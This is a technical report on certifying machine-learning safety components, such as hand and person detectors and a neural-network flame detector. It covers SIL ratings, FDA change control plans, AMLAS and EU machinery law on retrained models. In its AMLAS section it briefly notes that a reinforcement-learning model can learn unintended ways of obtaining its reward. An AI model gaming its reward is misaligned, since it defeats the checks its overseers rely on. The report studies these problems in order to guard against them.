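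According to IFA, its tests varied skin colour, dirt, tattoos, lighting and the position of the hands. The saw also runs a self-check each time it starts. The blade will not turn unless the camera detects both of the operator's hands. The model does not learn during use.

The system passed its type examination only as an assistance system. To classify it as a protective device, IFA would have required proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible to provide for a system based on machine learning. The blade cover therefore has to stay, and it also keeps sawdust and splinters away from the operator.

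IFA's demand for proof that covers all hands is stricter than IEC 61508, which accepts that a safety function will sometimes fail and limits how often. No number of successful tests could provide such proof. A laser scanner misses some objects too, but unlike the maker of a hand detector, its maker can state in advance which ones. IFA's decision makes more sense as a response to not knowing which hands a detector will miss than as a rule that a protective device must be perfect.

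Altendorf has since changed the model. Its *HAND GUARD* (2026) reports that saws delivered since August 2025 have an expanded AI database, which reduces unintended activations. The new model may be better at distinguishing hands from wood, or it may be less sensitive to both. Only a test with hands can show which, so after a change like this the tests of skin colour, dirt, lighting and hand position need to be repeated. The announcement does not mention whether an examiner repeated them. The change does not affect the evidence for the blade cover, which limits the harm if the new model is worse.

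### AI as the only part that recognises the danger

The NeuraSafe camera is the product closest to the detector planned for the robot cell. Its Czech maker, Invanta, announced in 2025 that the sensor was certified to SIL 1 and called it the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified at that level. Brno Region describes the device as a small box with a camera and a neural network that analyses what happens around the machine, so the part that makes the decision is learned. The trade paper Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to TÜV and reports that the camera can slow a robot when somebody enters an outer zone, stop it when they enter an inner one, and replace a fence.

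Neither account gives a certificate number, a software version or a PFH, so a buyer would have to ask Invanta for the certificate and the safety manual. SIL 1 allows ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2, which the robot cell needs. Invanta's founder says the company is working on higher levels.

A general web search in December 2026 found no certificate above SIL 1 for a sensor that recognises people with a trained model, though the certifiers' own product lists may contain one. Researchers are still working on how to justify such sensors. One paper on this, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026), presents AI as a promising way to avoid the excessive restrictions that conventional safeguards place on autonomous machines.

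An ultrasonic sensor made by the Norwegian company Sonair has reached SIL 2 without Sonair having to prove that it can tell a person from a pallet. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) defines the sensor's safety function as detecting persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability, which is a size limit like the one for a laser scanner.

Outside person detection, a learned component has held a certificate at SIL 3 for many years in the FL4000H, a flame detector for industrial plants. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) explains that the detector uses an artificial neural network to avoid false alarms from lightning, reflected sunlight, arc welding and hot objects. A diagram in the brochure by MSA Safety (2024), which now owns General Monitors, shows the network between the infrared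 sensors and the alarm output, so if the network wrongly classifies a fire as welding, there is no alarm.

*Flame detection system*, a patent document, describes how developers train a detector of this design. They record 30-second tests with flames, with false-alarm sources and with neither, and adjust the network until its output matches the known condition. They then copy the same fixed weights onto every unit of the model, so the network is frozen in the same sense as the person detector. The network is tiny, with perhaps four to eight artificial neurons in its middle layer, while a person detector can have millions of parameters. According to the patent, training on a butane lighter, a propane torch and burning heptane was enough for the network to detect methane, petrol and all other flames.

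The certificate rates the detector as suitable for SIL 3 without a backup, with a PFD of 0.000024, which can be reproduced from the other figures on the page. Dangerous failures that the detector cannot find by itself occur 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Plants test the detector every 90 days, so such a failure lasts 1,080 hours on average, which contributes 0.000014. The four hours allowed for repairing any dangerous failure contribute another 0.00001. These two contributions add up to the whole PFD, so it does not include fires that the network fails to recognise.

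FM Approvals also certified compliance with Part 3, the software part, but the certificate does not explain how the examiners judged the trained weights. The original report dates from April 2009, before the 2010 edition that the certificate now cites. The three later supplements cover additional gas sensors, a change of address and a corrected typing error in a failure rate, and none describes a new assessment of the software. The FL4000H shows that a certifier has accepted a neural network at SIL 3, but another supplier cannot easily follow the example without knowing what evidence persuaded the certifier.

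Flames might be an easier case than hands or people. When carbon compounds burn, the hot carbon dioxide gives off strong infrared light at a wavelength of about 4.3 micrometres, so physics explains much of what the network has to learn. The input also comes from a few sensors instead of a picture. MSA Safety also lists approval to EN 54-10, the European standard for flame detectors, which uses defined test fires in roughly the way a test rod is used for a scanner.

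New weights for such a detector would be a software change, so the fire tests, the false-alarm tests and the software assessment would have to be revisited. The existing evidence for the sensors, the electronics and their failure rates would still apply. The patent document describes a central controller that could send new weights to detectors already installed in a plant. If those weights made the network miss half of all fires, the PFD on the certificate would still be 0.000024. An owner could not tell from the certificate that the network had changed, because it identifies the detector by its model name and safety manual and gives no version for the firmware or the network.

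MSA has since released a successor, the FL5000, which uses three neural networks, according to an article in Chromatography Today. The 2024 certificate does not list the FL5000, so a plant that replaces an FL4000H with one cannot carry over the SIL 3 rating, even though both models detect the same flames.

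## Can an approval cover future versions of a model in advance?

Suppose the owner of the robot cell has installed both the camera and radio tags for the workers, so the detector is allowed to miss one entry in 50,000. A certifier has approved version 1 of the model. In the first winter, the detector misses two people in dark hooded coats, and only their tags stop the robot. The supplier could add pictures of such coats to the training data and retrain the model within a week, but the certificate covers only version 1, and a new assessment might last until spring.

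### Frozen, retrained and continually learning models

A certificate tied to one software version suits a frozen model. It suits the alternatives less well:

| Type of model | When its parameters change | What a certificate could name | What happens to the test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never during use | One exact version | They stay valid while the conditions of use stay the same |
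| Periodically retrained | At each release | Each release, or a plan that every release must follow | The supplier has to repeat the tests for each release |
| Learning during use | Continually, perhaps differently in each machine | The starting version and the limits on learning | They describe a model that soon no longer exists |

Retraining often changes only the model's parameters, so the owner may not notice any difference. However, a certificate for version 1 provides no assurance about version 2. The supplier can at least test version 2 before anyone relies on it, because the model is frozen between releases.

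Learning during use removes that opportunity. If each of the company's 1,000 cells adapted to its own workers, the company would soon have 1,000 different models, and a year without failures in one cell would be weak evidence about the others. One cell alone would need 600 years to collect the failure-free hours for SIL 2, and its model would keep changing during that time. A supplier could restrict the learning, for example by letting the model adjust only its brightness correction, within a range that engineers have tested in full.

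### The FDA's change plan

Medical regulators have worked on this problem for longer. As of 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed later updates separately (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*). US law now lets the FDA approve planned changes together with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the approved plan need no further application. The FDA first issued its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

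A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also states how often updates will come, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device gets the same one.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It contains the acceptance limits.
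3. The impact assessment compares the original device with the device after each change, and covers the combined effect of all the changes.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of the same type of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. Developers must not have access to the test data. The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a version does not meet its limits, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan.

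Hypothetical cases in the guidance show what a plan does and doesn't cover. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects almost as many real emergencies as the original did. A version that does both can be used without a new application. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker must submit a new application before advertising that ability. In another case, software that analyses skin lesions may be extended to new smartphones with good enough cameras, but not to thermal cameras, which its plan doesn't include.

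A listed change also falls outside the plan if the maker does not follow the plan's method. In one example from the guidance, the maker of software for ventilator settings carries out a listed change but has to judge the results against a different reference from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application. A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of the product or a court injunction.

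A plan can cover a model that learns during use. In the FDA's webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), officials confirmed that plans may include automatic updates and suggested setting boundaries for them. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

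The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, have used such a plan to update their model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the new version could not do worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

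Few AI devices authorised by the FDA have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the 794 authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), from a different selection. The research behind the lower figure did not establish why most makers go without a plan.

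### What would carry over to a SIL-rated function

Much of the plan resembles the change procedure in IEC 61508. The description corresponds to a change request, the protocol to a plan for verification and validation, and the impact assessment to an impact analysis. A supplier could write all three before the first assessment and ask the certifier to examine them along with version 1. The certifier could then name both the plan and the version on the certificate.

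The FDA can exempt a planned change from review because a statute allows it, but IEC 61508 has no exemption for planned changes. Even with a plan, the supplier would have to authorise each retraining, analyse its impact and repeat the validation. The plan could only save the wait for the certifier, and only if the certifier agreed to it. The EU's AI Act does exempt changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

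The comparison with medicine is weakest on testing. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans and alerts a specialist, found 87% of the blockages in its study, according to Feng and colleagues. About 175 patients with a blockage are enough to measure such a rate to within 5 percentage points, so testing a retrained version is practical. Each retrained version of the person detector would need 150,000 entries without a miss even with the radio tags, and 15 million without them, whether or not the test was agreed in advance.

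A plan would not have helped the owner replace the scanner with the camera either. When somebody at the webinar asked whether a plan could cover a move from conventional software to AI, Nicholas Petrick of the FDA called this "a little bit problematic", because the AI might need very different studies from those done for the original software. Similarly, nobody could have used the scanner's tests with a rod to set acceptance limits for recognising people.

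### Safety cases in modules

Under a change plan, someone must know which parts of the approval a new version affects. A modular safety case makes this easier by dividing the argument into modules, each with a claim, the exact evidence for it and its assumptions about other modules. When an item of evidence changes, engineers can find every claim that cites it.

This works only if the records identify versions precisely. "Test report for the detector" is too vague, because version 2 will have one too. The IET recommends configuration management for data, algorithm development and third-party code as well as for hardware and software. In the robot cell, the claim about missed people would cite the specific model file, set of recordings and test program used.

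AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides a structure for the part of the case that concerns a learned component. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, summarise its six stages. At each stage, the team fills in a template argument with the evidence it has collected, and if a later stage shows that the model misses a requirement, the team goes back. Applied to the person detector, the stages would look like this:

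| AMLAS stage | Claim about the detector | After retraining on hooded coats |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The detector has to find people who enter at the open side | Keep, if the use of the cell is the same |
| Safety requirements | It may miss one entry in 50,000 and must respond within 160 ms | Keep |
| Data management | The images cover the specified conditions | Argue again for the new images |
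| Model learning | The supplier trained and selected the model as planned | Argue again |
| Model verification | The model meets the requirements in independent tests | Repeat the tests |
| Model deployment | The detector works with the rest of the cell | Repeat the test of the complete chain |

In the second row, how far back the team has to go depends on the cause of the misses. If the specification listed hooded coats and the training images contained too few of them, the requirements stand. If nobody had thought of hoods, the specification was incomplete, and the team has to return to the requirements stage and ask what else is missing.

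Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Such a model has no fixed set of training images, so the data stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead. The development log has to record the reward, because a model can learn unintended ways of obtaining it. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while they work.

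Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal on at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of trips. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal on 60.2% of trips, averaged about 16 steps in unsafe zones and had collisions on 7.6% of trips. The developers therefore passed it to the verification team, which ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to more than 23 steps, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage.

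The hidden tests revealed a weakness that did not show in the averaged results of the developers' own tests. Those results were also weaker evidence than they appeared, because with 1,000 trials a measured rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57%, and an average of 16 steps does not show that every trip stayed below 20. Acceptance limits for a retrained model should therefore specify how certain the result must be and whether they apply to the average or to every case.

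### Retraining the person detector

Suppose the certifier of the robot cell's detector had approved a change plan along with version 1. The plan allows retraining on new images from the same type of camera, for the same cell and the same specification. After the two misses in winter, the work could go as follows:

1. The supplier files a change request that names the problem, and checks that the plan covers it. Hooded coats are in the specification, so it does.
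2. The supplier collects new images. AMLAS requires data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Here that means using the same camera model, having a second person check the marked figures, adding enough coats without crowding out other clothing, and covering both day and night shifts.
3. The supplier retrains the model, freezes it as version 2 and runs its own tests.
4. A separate team tests version 2 on recordings that the developers have never seen.
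5. If version 2 meets every limit, engineers install it in one cell and test the complete chain, from a person entering to the arm standing still. They keep version 1 ready in case they have to go back.
6. The supplier informs the owners and the certifier, and updates the version number in the safety manual.

Recordings make step 4 practical, because the team can replay 150,000 recorded entries through version 2 in days instead of waiting a year for new ones. But the old recordings contain hardly any hooded coats. If people wear such coats on 1% of entries, the team needs to combine 148,500 old recordings with 1,500 new ones of people entering in hooded coats. It can make the new recordings with the robot switched off.

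The plan sets these limits for release:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Missed people | None in 150,000 entries |
| Slowest response | 160 ms |
| Single images of crouching people that the model misses | At most 0.5 percentage points more than version 1 |
| False stops | No more than version 1 |

The limit on crouching people is there in case a better average hides new failures, and the limit on response time protects the safety distance. If version 2 needed 200 ms, the owner would have to move the boundary at least 64 mm farther from the arm before using the new version.

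The plan also has to state when the certifier must review a change. Reasonable triggers would be a new type of camera, a change to the specification, removal of the fence, or a request to relax a limit that a new version has failed. Another would be a failure to detect a person in conditions the tests had covered, because the tests would then have been misleading.

The share of entries made by people in hooded coats needs its own trigger, because the overall miss rate rises with it, so the owner would have to count those entries. No misses in 1,500 entries shows only that the detector misses fewer than one in 500 people in hooded coats. If they made up 30% of entries, a detector that had passed could miss about one entry in 1,700, roughly thirty times the allowance.

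### The dispute over continuous approval

Supporters of such plans argue that freezing an approved model can be dangerous. Suppose version 1 misses one in 50 people in hooded coats, and people wear these coats on 1% of entries. Those misses alone amount to one in 5,000 entries, ten times what the detector is allowed. If a new assessment takes four months, the cell either runs outside its target for that time or does without the detector. Security fixes raise the same problem, because an attacker who has found a pattern that hides people from the model can use it while the fix is being assessed.

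Some of this argument comes from vendors. In a March 2026 article, Sjoerd van der Zwaan, chief product officer of Solid Sands, argued that manufacturers can no longer test their software tools once and then freeze them, because security threats require regular patches, and recommended continuous testing instead. Solid Sands sells test suites for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, and profits from repeated testing. The article also concerns compilers rather than trained models, but regular patches do conflict with approvals that cover only a frozen version.

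The argument supports a fast route for urgent fixes more strongly than it supports advance approval. The owner could put the scanner back for the winter, which would reduce production but not safety. Without such a fallback, the case for a plan is much stronger.

One objection is that a test loses value each time a supplier uses it. If the certifier reports that version 2 missed a woman kneeling beside a pallet, the supplier will add pictures of people kneeling beside pallets to the training data. Version 3 will then pass that entry but may be no better at finding people in positions that nobody recorded. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes this danger and one protection against it, which is to give the developer less information about the results.

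As a rough calculation, suppose the supplier may submit five versions and learns only whether each has passed. Each submission has two possible results, so the choice of the second version can depend on two possible histories, the third on four, and so on. The supplier could therefore submit at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different models. To keep the total chance of accepting a bad one below 5%, the certifier can allow a 0.05 ÷ 31 chance of wrongly accepting each. The formula for failure-free tests then gives ln(31 ÷ 0.05) × 50,000, or about 321,000 recordings. This is little more than twice the 150,000 needed for a single test, so the objection is a reason to use larger, secret test sets rather than to refuse to reuse any. But a supplier who is told only that a version failed will find it harder to correct the fault.

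Small changes can also add up. Suppose version 1 misses 3% of single images of crouching people, and the plan requires only that each version be no more than 0.5 percentage points worse than the one before. After eight updates, the miss rate could be 7% even though every update met the limit. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces. In their simulations, performance regularly decayed under simple approval rules.

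Comparing every version with version 1, as the robot cell's plan does, would stop the decline at 3.5% if the measurements were exact. But it would also allow a much improved version 5 to be replaced by a version 6 that is no better than version 1, which is a reason to compare with the latest version as well. Because measurements are not exact, an unacceptable model can also pass by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable model, and the supplier submits 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Feng and colleagues tested stricter rules that limit errors over the whole series of updates. These rules controlled the decline and still approved most of the real improvements, but only for a population that stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*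 (2020) notes that standard corrections for repeated tests lose their guarantee when conditions drift. The recordings for the robot cell would therefore need replacing as clothing, lighting and work habits change.

The hardest objection to answer is that the maker decides whether its own changes fit the plan. The FDA's procedure leaves this decision to the maker, which records it in its own files. If the maker later applies for a further change, the agency expects a summary of the earlier updates but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Feng and colleagues point out that makers have also changed medical products for commercial reasons, such as selling a supposedly improved version or making comparison harder for competitors. A supplier under pressure to reduce false stops has a similar motive to interpret a plan loosely.

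The FDA has legal penalties to discourage this, whereas a private certifier can do little more than withdraw its certificate. To compensate, the certifier could keep the recordings itself, run the replay for each version and report only a pass or a fail. The supplier would then wait days for a test instead of months for an assessment, and would no longer decide alone whether version 2 was good enough. Someone would still have to judge whether the recordings represent the people who enter the cell this winter.

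## When does EU machinery law require a new conformity assessment?

European Union law sets its own conditions for changed machines, even if a supplier and a certifier have agreed in advance how to handle new versions of a model. Anyone who makes certain changes to a machine must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a machine meets the essential health and safety requirements. From 20 January 2027, these conditions come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

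The Directive has no rule for machines altered after sale. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the Regulation, describes such alterations as common practice and warns that the machines may no longer meet the requirements. The Regulation therefore introduces the term "substantial modification". This is much narrower than "modification" in IEC 61508, which covers changes of any size.

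The date of the change determines which law applies to the robot cell. If the owner replaces the scanner in December 2026, the Directive still applies. If the owner makes a substantial modification in February 2027, the cell has to meet the new Regulation, even though its builder followed the Directive.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(16) sets four conditions, and a change has to meet all of them:

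- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its first sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- That hazard or risk requires either extra guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

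The timing of the change is rarely in doubt, because the robot cell has already been running for years. New software counts as a change, just as a new sensor does.

Whether the change was planned depends on the cell's builder. If the builder's risk assessment and instructions cover a particular camera as an option, an owner who fits that camera does not make a substantial modification. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), a manufacturer's risk assessment should cover future software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. Neither the recitals nor the articles specify how detailed this foresight must be. A line in the manual such as "sensors may be upgraded" would be a weak basis for exempting the person detector from a new conformity assessment, because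 the builder cannot have assessed the risks of a model that nobody had trained.

The effect on risk is harder to judge. The arm is still the hazard, but if the detector misses crouching workers whom the scanner would have caught, the arm now poses a greater risk to them. The risk may have fallen for workers who lean in over the scanner's beam. The Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury, but does not specify whether a lower risk for some people can offset a higher one for others. If the scanner was also preventing collisions with carts by accident, those collisions could count as a new hazard.

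Most changes fall outside the definition of a substantial modification because they do not make extra protection necessary. Suppose the camera sends the same two signals as the scanner it replaces, the controller stays as it is, and the cell needs no other safeguard. The change is probably not substantial, because the owner has replaced a protective device without adding one. A stricter reader could count the camera as an added device, but the definition concerns protection that the change makes necessary, and here the camera is the change.

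Now suppose the detector misses too many people to be relied on alone, so workers also need radio tags, and an engineer has to reprogram the safety controller to read them. The modification is then substantial, because the higher risk requires a new protective device and a change to the safety control system. It would still be substantial if the owner left out the tags, because the test is whether the risk requires these changes.

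| Change to the robot cell | Modification under IEC 61508? | Substantial modification under EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| An identical scanner replaces a broken one | No | No |
| The scanner receives new firmware that the cell's builder had planned for | Yes | No |
| A camera replaces the scanner, and the cell needs no other protection | Yes | Probably not |
| A camera replaces the scanner, and the cell also needs radio tags and a reprogrammed controller | Yes | Yes, unless the builder planned it |
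| The owner removes the fence and has to add sensors on three sides | Yes | Yes, unless the builder planned it |

An owner who relies on a camera instead of a fence may also have trouble showing that the modified cell complies at all. EU machinery experts were divided in April 2026 over whether physical guards should be the only acceptable solution, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). France argued at the meeting that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, conflicts with the Regulation because the draft allows alternatives to physical guards where these are impractical.

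Under this definition, an owner who replaces the scanner with a trained detector may need no new conformity assessment, even though the change reopens much of the evidence under IEC 61508. Yet a heavier robot that only needs stronger floor anchors could require one. The definition seems to be based on how much new protection the machine needs, which is a poor guide to how much of the old evidence is no longer valid.

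Official guidance may eventually settle some of these cases. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) reports that work on substantial modification for the Commission's guide to the Regulation was progressing slowly after two meetings.

### Who becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18, a person or company that makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine. Private individuals who modify machines for their own use are exempt. The owner of the robot cell would have to assess the risks, compile a technical file, carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. The owner would also have to keep the file for at least ten years.

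Because the detector's sensor data control a safety operation, this file should describe the detector's capabilities and limits, its data, and how the supplier developed and tested it. The owner can get most of this only from the supplier, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to provide it.

The owner does not have to redo the whole file. Under the recitals, the owner need not repeat tests or write new documents for those machines in an assembly that the modification does not affect. The robot and the machine tool form an assembly, so the owner can keep the existing documents for the machine tool if the risk assessment shows that the camera does not affect it. The robot's file must contain test reports, but they need not all be new. Old brake tests can stay if they are still valid. However, the original builder only has to keep its file available to the authorities and may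 refuse to give the owner a copy.

Importers and distributors face a broader test. Under Article 17, they become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change creates no new hazard and requires no extra guard. A dealer who replaces the scanner with a camera in a new cell before selling it would take on a manufacturer's duties, while an owner who did the same a year later might not. The difference is understandable, since the dealer's customers would otherwise receive a cell that no longer matched the builder's declaration, but making the replacement after the sale does not make it any safer for the owner's workers.

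The Regulation does not apply to a spare safety component that replaces an identical one and is supplied by the manufacturer of the original machine. If the owner buys the same scanner directly from the scanner's maker, the scanner has to comply with the Regulation, but fitting it is still a repair. Under the recitals, a repair is not a substantial modification as long as it doesn't affect the machine's compliance. The spare-part exemption does not cover replacing a scanner with a camera, because the two are not identical.

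### Records of software and limits on learning

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which sets the essential requirements for control systems, has several rules that matter for trained models. The machine must log each version of its safety software uploaded after the sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. Section 1.1.9 adds that the machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at any time. These rules would let an inspector check whether a machine is running the assessed version.

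The manufacturer must also set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. It would be very hard to show that a detector meets this requirement if it changes how it identifies people during use, but a model that only corrects brightness within a tested range might meet it.

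Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on the decisions of its safety software and keep that data for one year.

The text does not specify how detailed these records must be. If workers enter the robot cell five times an hour for 5,000 hours a year, a record of each time the robot stops for a person contains about 25,000 decisions a year. A record of the detector's decision on every image, at 30 images a second, contains 540 million. The shorter record needs much less storage, but it has no entry for a person the detector missed, which is the event an investigator would most want to examine.

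### Which products need a third party

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Manufacturers of products in Part A must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with systems of this kind built in.

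Part B includes protective devices that detect people, such as laser scanners. Manufacturers may assess these scanners themselves if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to this kind of device and cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards that give a legal presumption of conformity once the Commission has published their references. If the standards don't cover a relevant requirement, a notified body has to take part here too.

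According to the recitals, a machine does not need new third-party certification just because its builder has installed a safety component that a third party has already assessed. When a builder develops a Part A system for its own machine, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit the notified body's assessment to that system. For example, a notified body that assesses a built-in person detector doesn't have to assess the machine's gripper.

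The move from the Directive to the Regulation works similarly. Certificates under the Directive remain valid until they expire, but the products must also meet any new requirements that apply to them. According to the minutes of the April meeting, a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate for cybersecurity, AI safety, or both, and keep the old one for everything else.

### Does a frozen model have "self-evolving behaviour"?

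The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A model that learns during use clearly has it. The dispute is about whether a frozen model, which changed only during training, has it too.

Several parts of the text suggest that lawmakers did not mean to cover frozen models. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that carries out only certain automated functions. Under Annex III, manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which implies that the behaviour changes after sale. An earlier version of the list of safety components, available through IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange, included "Software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems". The final list no longer mentions AI systems in general and has a separate entry for self-evolving components, so lawmakers may have meant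 to narrow the category.

Others think frozen models do qualify. Pierrick Balaire argues in an article on the Cristal Standards website (2025) that what matters under the law is a system's capacity to adapt, regardless of when the learning took place. On this reading, the rules cover pre-trained neural networks, including models trained by reinforcement learning that no longer change. The article promotes Intertek's AI testing, and Intertek would gain customers if this reading prevailed. The article also cites "expert interpretations" without naming any.

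The law's purpose supports the broad reading better than the narrow one. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of self-evolving systems. A frozen person detector also depends on its data, is opaque, and decides without human help when the robot stops. The narrow reading would also leave the category nearly empty, because section 1.2.1 forbids almost any learning that could make a safety function dangerous. However, recital 55 is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers every trained model, because a frozen model cannot learn anything more.

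How much depends on the answer varies with who sells the detector:

| Product | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with a frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, until a suitable harmonised standard exists |
| Frozen person detector that a machine builder develops for its own unlisted machines | Notified body, for the detector only | The builder's own assessment |

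The camera for the robot cell is in the first row, so its supplier needs a notified body either way. The existing sensor standards do not fit it, and the Commission is adding restrictions to harmonised standards where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. The choice of reading matters more to a builder that trains its own detector, because the narrow reading would let it approve its own model without outside examination. Until the question is settled, that builder would be wise to involve a notified body, since an authority could later adopt the broad reading and find that the builder had skipped a compulsory assessment.

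Experts have found it hard to agree on the Commission's guide, which is meant to help. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) reported that its subgroup on AI safety functions and safety software had 41 members and planned three drafting teams. By April 2026 the members held such a "wide variety of positions" that their leader had written a basic proposal for them to comment on. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a trade page last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the draft on AI still lacked full approval in October. The four chapters the Commission has released cover cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines.

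Even a finished guide would not be binding. When the European Trade Union Institute asked at the April meeting whether the guide could clarify an ambiguous rule on seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text. The same applies to anything the guide says about self-evolving behaviour.

### Reporting a new version

Suppose a notified body has examined the camera with version 1 of the model and issued a type-examination certificate, which lasts at most five years. Under Annex VII, the supplier has to inform the notified body of any modifications to the approved type that may affect its conformity or the conditions of the certificate. Such modifications need additional approval, which the notified body gives as an addition to the original certificate.

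A retrained model falls under this rule. If the supplier planned the retraining from the start, an owner who installs the retrained model does not make a substantial modification, but the supplier still needs the notified body's approval. Annex VII has no exemption for changes that follow a pre-agreed plan.

The review can be limited, however, because the notified body carries out the relevant tests "where necessary in the light of the changes made". For version 2, it could ask for new detection tests and keep its earlier findings on the camera's housing and electronics. A good change plan could speed up this review by settling the tests and limits beforehand.

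A supplier that expects to retrain often might choose the full quality assurance procedure, in which the notified body approves and monitors the supplier's system for designing, making and testing its products, instead of certifying one type. If that system covered retraining in enough detail, the supplier could probably release version 2 without waiting for an addition to a certificate. This procedure comes closest to approving future versions in advance, but it depends heavily on the notified body's ability to judge the retraining process.

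Retraining a certified detector on pictures of hooded coats requires a notified body's approval. But replacing a robot cell's laser scanner with that detector may require no new assessment of the cell, even though the detector's certificate does not cover the cell.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that requires third-party assessment under certain other EU laws. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and enable human oversight, among other duties.

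Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where these duties apply directly alongside the product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to Section B, where very little of the Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's main technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

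For about eighteen months after January 2027, AI in machinery will therefore be subject only to the Machinery Regulation's own rules. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for safety components in other products to the same date, so the move alone did not cause this delay. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

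The 2028 requirements will apply only to AI that counts as high-risk, which makes the dispute over frozen models more important. If a builder's own frozen detector doesn't need assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, it may not count as high-risk, and the builder could avoid the 2028 requirements as well.

The AI Act defines substantial modification separately, in Article 3(23). A change to an AI system is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not mention guards, protective devices or mechanical strength. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and whoever made the change takes on the provider's duties.

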